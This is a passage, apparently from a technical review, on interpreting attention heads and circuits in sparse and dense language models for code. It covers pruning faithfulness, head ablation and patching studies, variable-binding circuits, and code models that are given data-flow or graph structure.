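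A head that attends to one specific token can offset dilution by scoring that token higher, but an averaging head has no single token to score higher.

Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the averaging method may not be peculiar to sparse training. But this doesn't prove that the dense models contain the same circuit, since many kinds of attention head spread their attention more widely as a text grows. The misleading comment would be a more specific test, because it should cause errors only in a model that counts opening brackets regardless of their position, but the paper reports only the long-list result for dense models.

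The three-step account also simplifies the sparse model. Layer 3 repeats the averaging and amplifies the result, but the researchers removed it from the circuit and scaled up the signal from layer 2 to compensate. To check that layer 3 was redundant, they replaced its contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss on the training data by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it completely.

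### Finding a variable's type

In one program from the third task, `current = set()` comes before a loop over a graph node's neighbours. When `current` appears again after the loop, the model should continue with `.add`. It uses the two-head lookup, with the variable's name stored at `set()`.

The first head has to find `current` just before `set()`, although most of these models have no positional encoding. Gao and colleagues describe this head as attending to recent tokens. They also noticed that some key entries in their models grow steadily through the text, which gives later tokens higher scores. The head may rely on this growth, since the causal mask gives a model some positional information even without an explicit encoding.

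The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the other two. The researchers inferred the algorithm by inspecting the pruned nodes, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls such accounts of harder tasks partial explanations. The researchers report no attack on the full model like those for brackets. The variable in this version of the task is always called `current`, so the circuit could have learned to search for that word. Another of the 20 tasks varies the name, but the paper doesn't describe a circuit for it.

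The programs in that other task come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in whether the variable starts as a set or a string. Activation patching between them would leave the name unchanged, so the head that copies it would seem to do nothing. Mean ablation removes the name and shows that the head matters. This limitation of patching also explains why it did not show Wu and colleagues which heads wrote the variable names.

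OpenAI released the weights of the model containing the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so other researchers can test the circuits. The model has about 0.4 billion parameters, including those that are zero.

### Pruned circuits that differ from the full model

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the model it came from. Drori investigated this for the Anthropic Fellows Program and published the results on the forum LessWrong. Drori reimplemented the training and pruning methods, but used two-layer models and English sentences.

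Pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model completes "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The circuit for the nonsense version had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does favour real behaviour, but a low loss and a small circuit don't guarantee that the circuit reflects real behaviour.

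This can happen because pruning can disable any combination of thousands of nodes. Disabling a node removes its effect on all the others, so some combination may produce almost any simple output. Drori found that layer normalisation, which rescales the final vector, makes this easier. With most nodes gone, the vector is shorter and the rescaling magnifies what remains, so a few nodes with small effects can determine the answer. Holding the rescaling at its original strength led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

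The second problem is that pruning can change what nodes do, including attention heads. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name, as a head that looks up a name should. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of its query or key entries, so its attention was uniform. The circuit still worked because the value entries it kept responded almost only to names. Anyone who studied the circuit alone would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, and would miss how the model finds the name. Other nodes also changed function, including one that detected questions in a pruned circuit but not in the full model.

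The pruned circuits also often generalised differently from the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had learned the second rule.

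These results don't carry over directly to the Python circuits. Drori set disabled nodes to zero instead of to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, matching a pronoun took about 100 nodes instead of 10. Choosing an ablation is a known problem in such experiments, and *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which these experiments often vary. Drori also criticizes only the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake.

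The Python circuits are not fully faithful either. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of every supposedly irrelevant node with its value from another, randomly chosen text. If the nodes are irrelevant, the answer should not change. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural values should hurt performance more often than they help. The nonsense task weakens that argument, since pruning can search for the rare combinations that help. Making 256 attempts per task and looking for the smallest circuit strengthens the selection for such combinations.

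The bracket circuit has the best independent support, because it correctly predicted two surprising errors by the full model. It has this support even though it might seem the most exposed to the criticism, since it depends on uniform attention, the pattern that pruning produced artificially in the pronoun task. The string circuit has weaker support, from the behaviour of one of its nodes across the training data. The variable-type circuit is the most relevant of the three to long-range dependencies, but its predictions still need to be tested on the full model. One test would be to add a second variable with a different type, or reassign `current`, and check whether the full model makes the errors that the circuit implies.

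Whether sparse and dense models share a circuit can also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs written in the proof language Lean. To prove "*p* and *q*", for example, a model has to find the names of the assumptions that establish *p* and *q* and ignore an irrelevant one, which resembles looking up variables. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share many of their ten most important heads. But several heads had tied scores, and the agreement fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. Comparing groups of connections gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

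### Explaining single weights

Pruning starts from a task, so it can't show what a component does outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights instead. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters.

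If a function is good, restoring the weight only on tokens where the function returns true should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only on the other tokens should undo little. If the first restores 90% of the lost performance and the second 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes functions that score well by being true almost everywhere.

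The researchers tested the sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The last column of the table includes only weights whose functions also held up reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Interpretable on new text | Reliably interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
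| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions, so the advantage of sparse models seems real. This advantage does not depend on pruning to a task, so it adds to the evidence from the smaller circuits. Still, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable explanation.

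One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. How well this weight can be explained depends on the kind of explanation allowed. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When the function could also use the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

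The study is less informative about long-range dependencies. Its percentages cover weights in the feed-forward layers, not in attention heads. Even the longer functions rarely used more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked a condition such as "inside an open string" over a whole program. A weight involved in a distant lookup could therefore be counted as uninterpretable even if its role is simple. The functions also predict only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that this doesn't explain what the weight computes.

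### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units designed for dense multiplication can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the extra computation, but they expect that sparse models will always need more than dense ones and are unlikely to match the best of them.

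With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model, which has more total weights, predicts code better and has smaller circuits. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists both the cost and this limit on size as unsolved. Circuits for complicated behaviour in a larger model might also be too big for a person to understand, even if every node were clear.

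Researchers can instead use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its internal vectors into those of a four-layer dense model and back. They took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's internal signal for the quote type from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to the signal that distinguishes `while True` from `return True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker. The dense model seems to use related information in both cases, although neither experiment identifies the attention heads that carry it.

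## Removing or swapping heads in pretrained models

Researchers can switch off a head in a large dense model, or replace its output, and see whether the answer changes, even though nobody can read a nine-edge circuit off the model's weights. An attention map can't show whether the answer depends on the head. Even if a head gives 0.9 of its attention from the last `x` to the `7` on line 1, another head may already have copied the number there, or later layers may not use it.

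### The debate over attention as explanation

An early debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions concerned recurrent networks with one attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights in these networks often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, such as the effect of leaving a word out. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found many that barely changed the prediction. They argued that the original weights do not explain a prediction if very different weights can produce the same one.

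Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. This gave them a lot of freedom, because the film reviews in one dataset averaged 179 tokens, each with its own weight to adjust, while the network's output was a single number for "positive" or "negative".

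Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. With uniform attention weights, the F-score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For detecting diabetes in hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did help there. They then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. These networks were as accurate as the originals, but their attention differed less from the original than the weights Jain and Wallace had found.

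The alternative weights were also less useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could also produce the predictions.

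Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation can be plausible (it makes sense to a person) without being faithful to what the network computes. The alternative attention patterns they trained are a reason not to treat attention as the one faithful account, and so are the bracket-matching transformers of Wen and colleagues, which had similar accuracy but very different attention maps.

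### Pruning heads from translation models

Two 2019 studies removed whole heads from transformers. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig set the output of one head at a time to zero in a model that translated English into French. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which processes the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed. In four of those cases, the translations improved. Most layers still worked well with only their best head.

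Many heads that seem unnecessary when removed one at a time are necessary as a group. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in the language model BERT before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more made it drop sharply.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. Their result probably differs from that of Michel and colleagues partly because they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could take over some of the removed heads' work. Their result shows how few heads the task requires, whereas Michel and colleagues measured how many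 heads a finished model relies on.

The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, and others followed a grammatical relation. Voita and colleagues labelled a head as grammatical only if it clearly beat a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. For example, the best head for linking a verb to its direct object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. In this case, the heads that mattered could be identified from their attention maps.

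More recent theory is consistent with these findings. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model in which all but roughly one head per hidden feature of the data could be removed with little loss.

### What each kind of intervention can show

Removing heads one at a time can miss their importance if the model needs only one of them. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 2. With both heads in place, the right answer has a logit of 6. With one removed, it has 3, which is still the highest, so accuracy doesn't drop. With both removed, it has 0, and the model answers incorrectly.

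In this example, the shrinking margin would still reveal the heads' contribution. A backup head is harder to detect because it contributes little until another head fails, and then makes up for the loss. Removing the main head may then change neither the answer nor the margin. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that this undermines the idea that each head has a fixed importance, since the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

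Patching avoids some of these problems by replacing a head's output instead of deleting the head. In ordinary activation patching, later components respond to the replaced output, so the result includes every route by which the head affects the answer. Path patching isolates one route by restoring the other components to their original values, so that only the head's direct effect remains (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026, *A Circuit for Plural Reference*).

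| Intervention | What a changed answer shows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head | The model needs this head while the others are intact | Another head can hide the effect |
| Removing a group | The model needs something in the group | The damage may be general, and some members may be irrelevant |
| Activation patching | The head carries information that differs between the two prompts | A head that does the same thing in both prompts seems inactive |
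| Path patching | The information travels along a particular route | Other routes may carry it too |

Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any in training. Replacing the output with an average value reduces this risk. Researchers should also remove the same number of random heads from the same layers, to check whether a large drop in performance is specific to the heads they chose.

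### Closing parentheses in CodeLlama

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* shows that similar attention maps can be misleading. The paper tested CodeLlama-7b on 168 short prompts, each with a comment and an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(1`. The model had to supply all the missing closing parentheses in one token, here `)))`. It was always right when two or four were missing, but only 76.2% of the time when three were. All the errors came from lines with nine to eleven opening parentheses.

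The researchers used the logit lens to find which tokens each head promotes directly. This method multiplies a head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. Two heads stood out, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24). Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, so they seem to track how many parentheses the line has already closed.

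They use this information differently. L30H0 promotes the number of parentheses that the line still needs, but L27H24 always promotes two. For `print(str(1`, both heads support the right answer. For `print(str(str(1`, L30H0 promotes `)))` while L27H24 promotes `))`. Both heads could be labeled "tracks open parentheses", but that label would leave out that L27H24 works against the right answer when three or four parentheses are missing.

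The logit lens measures only what a head adds directly to the answer, not what later layers do with its output. The researchers did not remove either head.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Failure by Interference*, testing seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts that needed one to four closing parentheses. All the models were perfect with one or two, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

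For each head, the researchers checked whether its direct contribution favoured the right token over the three alternatives. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads did this at least 70% of the time for at least one number of parentheses. Most succeeded for only one number, and L30H0 was the only head that succeeded for all four. It was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. This comparison favours the head somewhat, because it had only four options while the model could choose any token. Still, the model contained a reliable signal that the rest of the network sometimes overrode.

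Most of the other heads promoted several answers at once. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, and they argue that errors occur when many unreliable components together outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100%, both with three missing parentheses and with four.

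Amplifying the same heads left the results for one and two parentheses intact, so a general bias towards longer answers can't explain this gain, and the heads must distinguish the cases. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about unreliable components, because the researchers strengthened the sound heads but did not remove the faulty ones. All the prompts also followed the same few templates and contained only nested calls to `str`, which Rai and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the effect. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, amplifying 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and raised Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

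The same study also shows clear redundancy in Pythia-6.9b, where amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. One set came from ranking heads by direct contribution and the other from activation patching. Anyone who had found only one set could have mistaken it for the model's only mechanism.

Amplifying heads that matter for a task can lower accuracy. GPT-2 Medium reached about 100% accuracy with ten amplified heads, but only 4% when the researchers also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier tokens. Those five heads supply information to later components, which may stop working properly when the signal is stronger than usual.

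### Nine heads that retrieve a variable

Patching can also separate retrieving a variable's value from using it. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, gave LLaMA-13B short arithmetic problems with two variables. They looked for components that bring the value of `x` to the last token before the model does the calculation.

Suppose `x` is 52, `y` is 30 and the model has to compute `x + y`. The right components should meet two requirements.

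1. If they receive their outputs from a run in which `x` is 12, the answer should change from 82 to 42.
2. If they receive their outputs from a run that asks for `x - y`, the answer should stay at 82, because the value of `x` is the same.

A component that writes the finished sum would pass the first test, because it would bring in 42, but fail the second, because it would bring in 22. Requiring a component to pass both tests rules out those that act after the calculation.

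Davies and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward layers a switch between 0 and 1. They trained the switches to meet both requirements with as few components as possible. The search selected nine heads, in or near layers 11 to 19, and feed-forward layer 27. For comparison, they repeated the search with only the first requirement.

| Components replaced | Answer follows the new value of `x` | Answer stays the same when the operation changes |
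|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten chosen by the first requirement | 93% | 11% |
| Ten chosen by both requirements | 84% | 82% |

With only the first requirement, the search selected ten feed-forward layers, mostly late ones, which probably write the result of the calculation. These layers were the wrong part of the model, despite a 93% success rate. The components selected using both requirements also worked on multiplication, with scores of 84% and 91%, although the search had used only addition and subtraction. This suggests that they retrieve the value the same way regardless of the operation.

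The evidence is modest. The test set had only 90 examples, and an answer counted as correct if its first digit was right. Davies and colleagues also replaced outputs only at the last token, so the experiment can't show how the model first connected the number to `x`. Wu and colleagues later traced a number through earlier tokens too, but in a small model trained for that purpose.

### When the contents of a box change

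In the arithmetic problems, each variable keeps its value. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies what happens when the link between a name and its content changes. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Box R and Box S are then swapped, and the model has to name the item in Box R.

Oh and Demberg's patching results suggest that the model keeps its original record of the boxes, stores the swap separately, and applies it only when a question comes, rather than updating the record as soon as it processes the swap. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the place where the prompt first mentions it, not from an updated representation of Box R. Replacing the vector at the end of the question also had a stronger effect than replacing the one at the end of the swap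 sentence. Several studies of entity tracking and assignment chains have likewise found that pretrained models do much of the computation only at the final question.

Path patching then identified four groups of heads in Gemma2-9B that act in sequence. The first group passes on information about the swap, and the second uses it to find the box whose original contents are now relevant. The third directs attention to those contents, and the fourth retrieves the object. Together, the groups contain 38 of the model's 672 heads.

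To test the circuit, Oh and Demberg replaced the output of every head outside the 38-head circuit with that head's average output. With only the circuit's heads intact, the model chose the right object with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. With three objects to choose from, 0.34 is about chance. The feed-forward layers stayed in place, so the 0.89 doesn't come from the 38 heads alone.

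| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

In a further experiment, Oh and Demberg changed only where the heads attend. They took attention weights from a second prompt that listed Box S before Box R, which made the answer the first object in the text instead of the second. Copying the third group's weights into the original run raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object there, by 6.79. When the second prompt instead changed the objects and kept the order of the boxes, copying the weights raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. The third group therefore determines which place the model retrieves from, regardless of which object is there.

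The match between queries and keys seems to rely on a binding ID, a tag that a box shares with its object. Shifting the queries in Gemma2-9B from one tag to another redirected the heads' strongest attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the keys to match largely cancelled the effect. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had most of the effect and shifting both did not cancel it, so similar circuits can use different codes.

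The nearest equivalent in Python is a swap of two variables:

```python
r = "rabbit"
s = "sock"
t = "toy"
r, s = s, r
print(r)
```

In both cases, the name in the question appears next to a value that is no longer right, so a head that only matches names would retrieve "rabbit". The model also has to use a later statement to reinterpret an earlier one.

Ordinary reassignment makes the old value obsolete, whereas a swap keeps both values. After `r = "cup"`, the new value is next to the name, and the model has to use it instead of the old one. The statement `s = r` has no counterpart among the boxes, because it leaves the rabbit in both variables, while a physical rabbit can be in only one box. The main experiments also had one swap, stated in English and always carried out. If a swap were inside an `if` or a loop, the model would have to compute whether it happened and how many times.

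### Four tasks in three models

Each of these studies looks for the heads responsible for one kind of behaviour. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) examines whether the same kinds of heads are responsible in different models, comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, of which it uses only about one billion for each token.

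The models had to complete four kinds of text:

- **Recipient:** after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the answer is "Mary".
- **Later year:** after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two digits above 32 are correct.
- **Next item:** the model continues a series of days, months, ordinals or numbers.
- **Binding:** after "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", the answer is "Paris".

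The binding task resembles looking up a variable, with people as the variable names and cities as the values. But it isn't code, and its prompts have only 13 tokens.

For each task and model, Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, such as heads that attend from the end of the text to the correct city. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of heads, each the same size as the group and from the same layers. The table shows the group with the largest relevant effect for each task and model, with the change in percentage points.

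| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads that attend to the repeated name, −32 | Heads that attend to the recipient, −18 |
| Later year | Heads that attend to the first year, −69 | No group changed accuracy much | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next item | Heads that attend to the current item, −38 | Heads that attend to the current item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
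| Binding | Heads chosen after excluding attention sinks, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cases have the same main cause at a comparable strength. The last row somewhat weakens this claim, since previous-token heads are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, and the effects differ by less than six points. The random controls also weaken two entries. In OLMo, removing random heads from the same layer lowered the next-item score by 57.5 points, which means that much of the 81-point loss from removing the selected heads is general damage to the first layer. In Pythia, removing random heads lowered the score on that task by 21 points, compared with 38 for the selected heads. Neither result meets Xu's standard for a main cause, which is an effect at least three times that of random heads.

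The broader finding holds despite these objections. All three models usually preferred the right name in the recipient task. Yet removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia and raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE, effects that nobody could have predicted from the attention maps.

### Heads that looked right but did harm

On the binding task, five heads in Pythia attended from the end of the text to the cities, with somewhat more weight on the right one, as heads that retrieve the answer should. Yet when Xu removed them, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. These individual gains add up to at least 65 points, compared with 37.4 for the group, so the heads' harmful effects must overlap. Katzy and colleagues had also increased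 the number of correct predictions by removing heads from StarCoder2, but they had not chosen those heads for seeming to retrieve the answer.

Part of the improvement may have come from making the model more likely to name a city at all, rather than from better binding. The intact Pythia favoured the right city over the wrong one in 73.2% of the prompts, but its accuracy was only 49.0% because it often predicted some other word. This can't explain the whole improvement, because removing the heads also increased the right city's lead over the wrong one, from 0.39 to about 1.43 logits.

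Xu attributes the harm to attention sinks. Four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities. By Xu's criterion, such heads make up 53.9% of all heads in Pythia, 68.0% in OLMoE and 78.1% in OLMo. Xu suggests that what the four heads bring from the first token competes with the information about the cities, but doesn't test this directly.

Excluding sink heads from the selection solved the problem in Pythia. Removing the five best remaining candidates, one of which had been in the original group, lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, so together these heads did support the task. But the same filter failed in OLMo, where all five original candidates were sink heads. Three of them helped with the task, one harmed performance and one made no difference. The five heads that replaced them had almost no effect. A head that attends mostly to a sink can still do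 useful work, so researchers can't discard sink heads automatically.

Heads that attend to the right city may also matter less than expected because the later head in the two-head lookup depends on a name that an earlier head has copied. Previous-token heads could do some of this copying, which would explain why OLMo and OLMoE lost more accuracy without them than without the heads that attend to the cities.

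Xu's experiments with the recipient task show how redundancy and the choice of measure can hide a head's role. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the recipient raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the effects added up, and the model then favoured the wrong name on average. The heads that attend to the recipient seemed unhelpful when removed alone, but they supported the correct answer when the other group was missing.

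In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy but reduced the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95, so measuring only accuracy would have made these heads seem to do nothing.

### Which head labels survive

Xu's results undermine the inference from where a head attends to what it contributes to a task. Descriptions of attention patterns can still be accurate, and a survey is right to report that a previous-token head attends to the previous token, as it does in all three models. But the selected groups of heads varied in their effect. Some were the main cause of the right answer, and others were a lesser cause, irrelevant or harmful. Only one harmful case is clear, the binding task in Pythia, but it is enough to show that a convincing attention pattern doesn't guarantee even whether the heads help or hurt.

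A causal test makes a head's label much more reliable, but only within limits. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites experiments in which a head's effect depended on the context and on other heads. In code, for example, head L27H24 helps when two parentheses are missing but hurts when three are. A useful label would therefore specify the model, task and measure as well as the head. The same applies to retrieval heads, which researchers identify by their copying from distant text.

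Xu goes further and argues that it makes no sense to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability, because each model has its own. The evidence for this is weaker. Xu studied only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could be accidents of training, like those that Bali and colleagues found between runs of the same design. The method also started from a short list of attention patterns, so if two models carried out the same steps using heads with different patterns, Xu's comparison would count them as having different causes.

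Oh and Demberg instead selected heads by their effect on the answer, and the heads in their circuits had broadly similar roles in Gemma and Llama. They took the names of the roles from earlier work, which may make the circuits look more alike than they are, and one role did not show up clearly in the smallest model. Even so, their results suggest that models may have more in common in the steps they carry out than in the attention patterns of the heads involved.

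## Models built with different attention

Researchers can also test ideas about long-range dependencies by training a model with modified attention and comparing it with an ordinary one. If ordinary attention already recovers data flow, giving a model the data flow should help little. Limiting how far a head can reach should make distant lookups less accurate if they need direct attention.

### Data flow as an attention mask

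GraphCodeBERT dates from 2020 and receives data flow as part of its input. Its design is easiest to follow on a short program:

```python
x = 7
y = x
print(y)
```

1. A parser finds the four places where a variable occurs. For each of them, Guo and colleagues add an extra token, called a node, to the end of the input.
2. They link the nodes according to where each value comes from. The first `x` supplies the second `x`, which supplies the `y` on line 2, which supplies the last `y`.
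3. A mask limits each node to itself, its own token in the code, and the nodes that supply its value. All other attention scores for the node become minus infinity.

| Node | Other nodes it can attend to | Code token it can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| `x`, line 1 | none | `x`, line 1 |
| `x`, line 2 | `x`, line 1 | `x`, line 2 |
| `y`, line 2 | `x`, line 2 | `y`, line 2 |
| `y`, line 3 | `y`, line 2 | `y`, line 3 |

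The mask adds a route for information without closing the existing ones, since the code tokens can still attend to one another freely and each variable's token can also attend to its node. The `7` has no node because it isn't a variable, so its information has to pass through the first `x` and then from node to node, taking five layers to reach the last one. But almost no other tokens compete for a node's attention, and inserting a thousand unrelated lines would not add any.

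Guo and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT on code search, the task of finding the function that matches an English description. A search scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The average score was 0.713 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.693 for the version without data flow.

Even this small difference may not be entirely due to data flow. In all six programming languages, the scores without data flow are identical to CodeBERT's. GraphCodeBERT started from CodeBERT's weights and trained on another 200,000 batches, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. GraphCodeBERT was also trained to predict hidden data-flow edges and to match nodes with their tokens. The score fell to 70.7% without the first task and to 70.3% without the second. Both of these versions probably had the same extra training as the full model, in which case it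 doesn't explain the drops.

The model also gave the nodes disproportionately more attention. In Python, they made up 19.4% of the combined nodes and code tokens but received 32.3% of the attention from the start token, whose vector the search uses. In JavaScript, they made up 5.4% and received 10.3%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that data flow matters. But every node stands for a variable, so the model may simply attend more to variables. Shuffling the edges would distinguish the two explanations.

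One of their examples does depend on tracking a variable. A function stores the sum of an array in `a` and the mean in `b`, then returns `a`, and the function's description mentions the sum. After a change to `return b`, the model's probability that the description fits fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Without data flow, the probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

### Program relations as a bias

*Global Relational Models of Source Code* (Hellendoorn, Singh and Bieber, 2020) introduced a less rigid method. Its model, GREAT, changes the attention score between two tokens if the program's graph links them, by an amount that depends on the kind of link. Tokens that aren't linked can still attend to each other. If the right token has a score of 4 and a thousand others score 0, adding 5 to its score raises its attention weight from 0.05 to 0.89.

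Zhang and colleagues tested this model, GREAT, on variable misuse, where the hand-designed graph added about six percentage points. But GREAT learned the task from scratch, so it could learn how variables work only from the task's own examples. A model already trained on large amounts of code should need less help from a graph.

According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), later designs such as StructCoder and CSA-Trans also built syntax-tree and data-flow links into their attention. Most of this work used small models and single functions or files.

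### Supplied structure in larger models

In *Code Graph Model (CGM)*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a graph mask to models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The graph covers a whole repository. Its nodes include files, classes and functions, and its edges record which of them contain, call, import or extend others. An encoder compresses each stretch of up to 512 tokens into one node token, which can attend only to neighbouring nodes in the graph.

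To test the mask, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version with an ordinary causal mask instead. The share of missing code it completed exactly fell from 51.6% to 48.7% in Java and from 46.2% to 42.2% in Python. (The paper's text gives larger drops, which don't match its table.) Both versions had the same node tokens, so the mask made the difference. The original model, without any graph, scored 49.4% and 43.2% when given plain text found by keyword search. The graph model's advantage over plain text was only two or three points, even though it had extra training on code completion that the original model seems not to have had. The nodes are also too coarse to show anything about single variables.

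Other recent designs leave attention unchanged and supply the structure in another way.

- Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, write a program as the sequence of grammar rules that builds its syntax tree, with ordinary tokens for names and values.
- *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) condenses a program's graph into 32 extra tokens in the prompt. *Modeling Code* (2025) uses a similar method with graphs of compiled code and reports gains on all its benchmarks.
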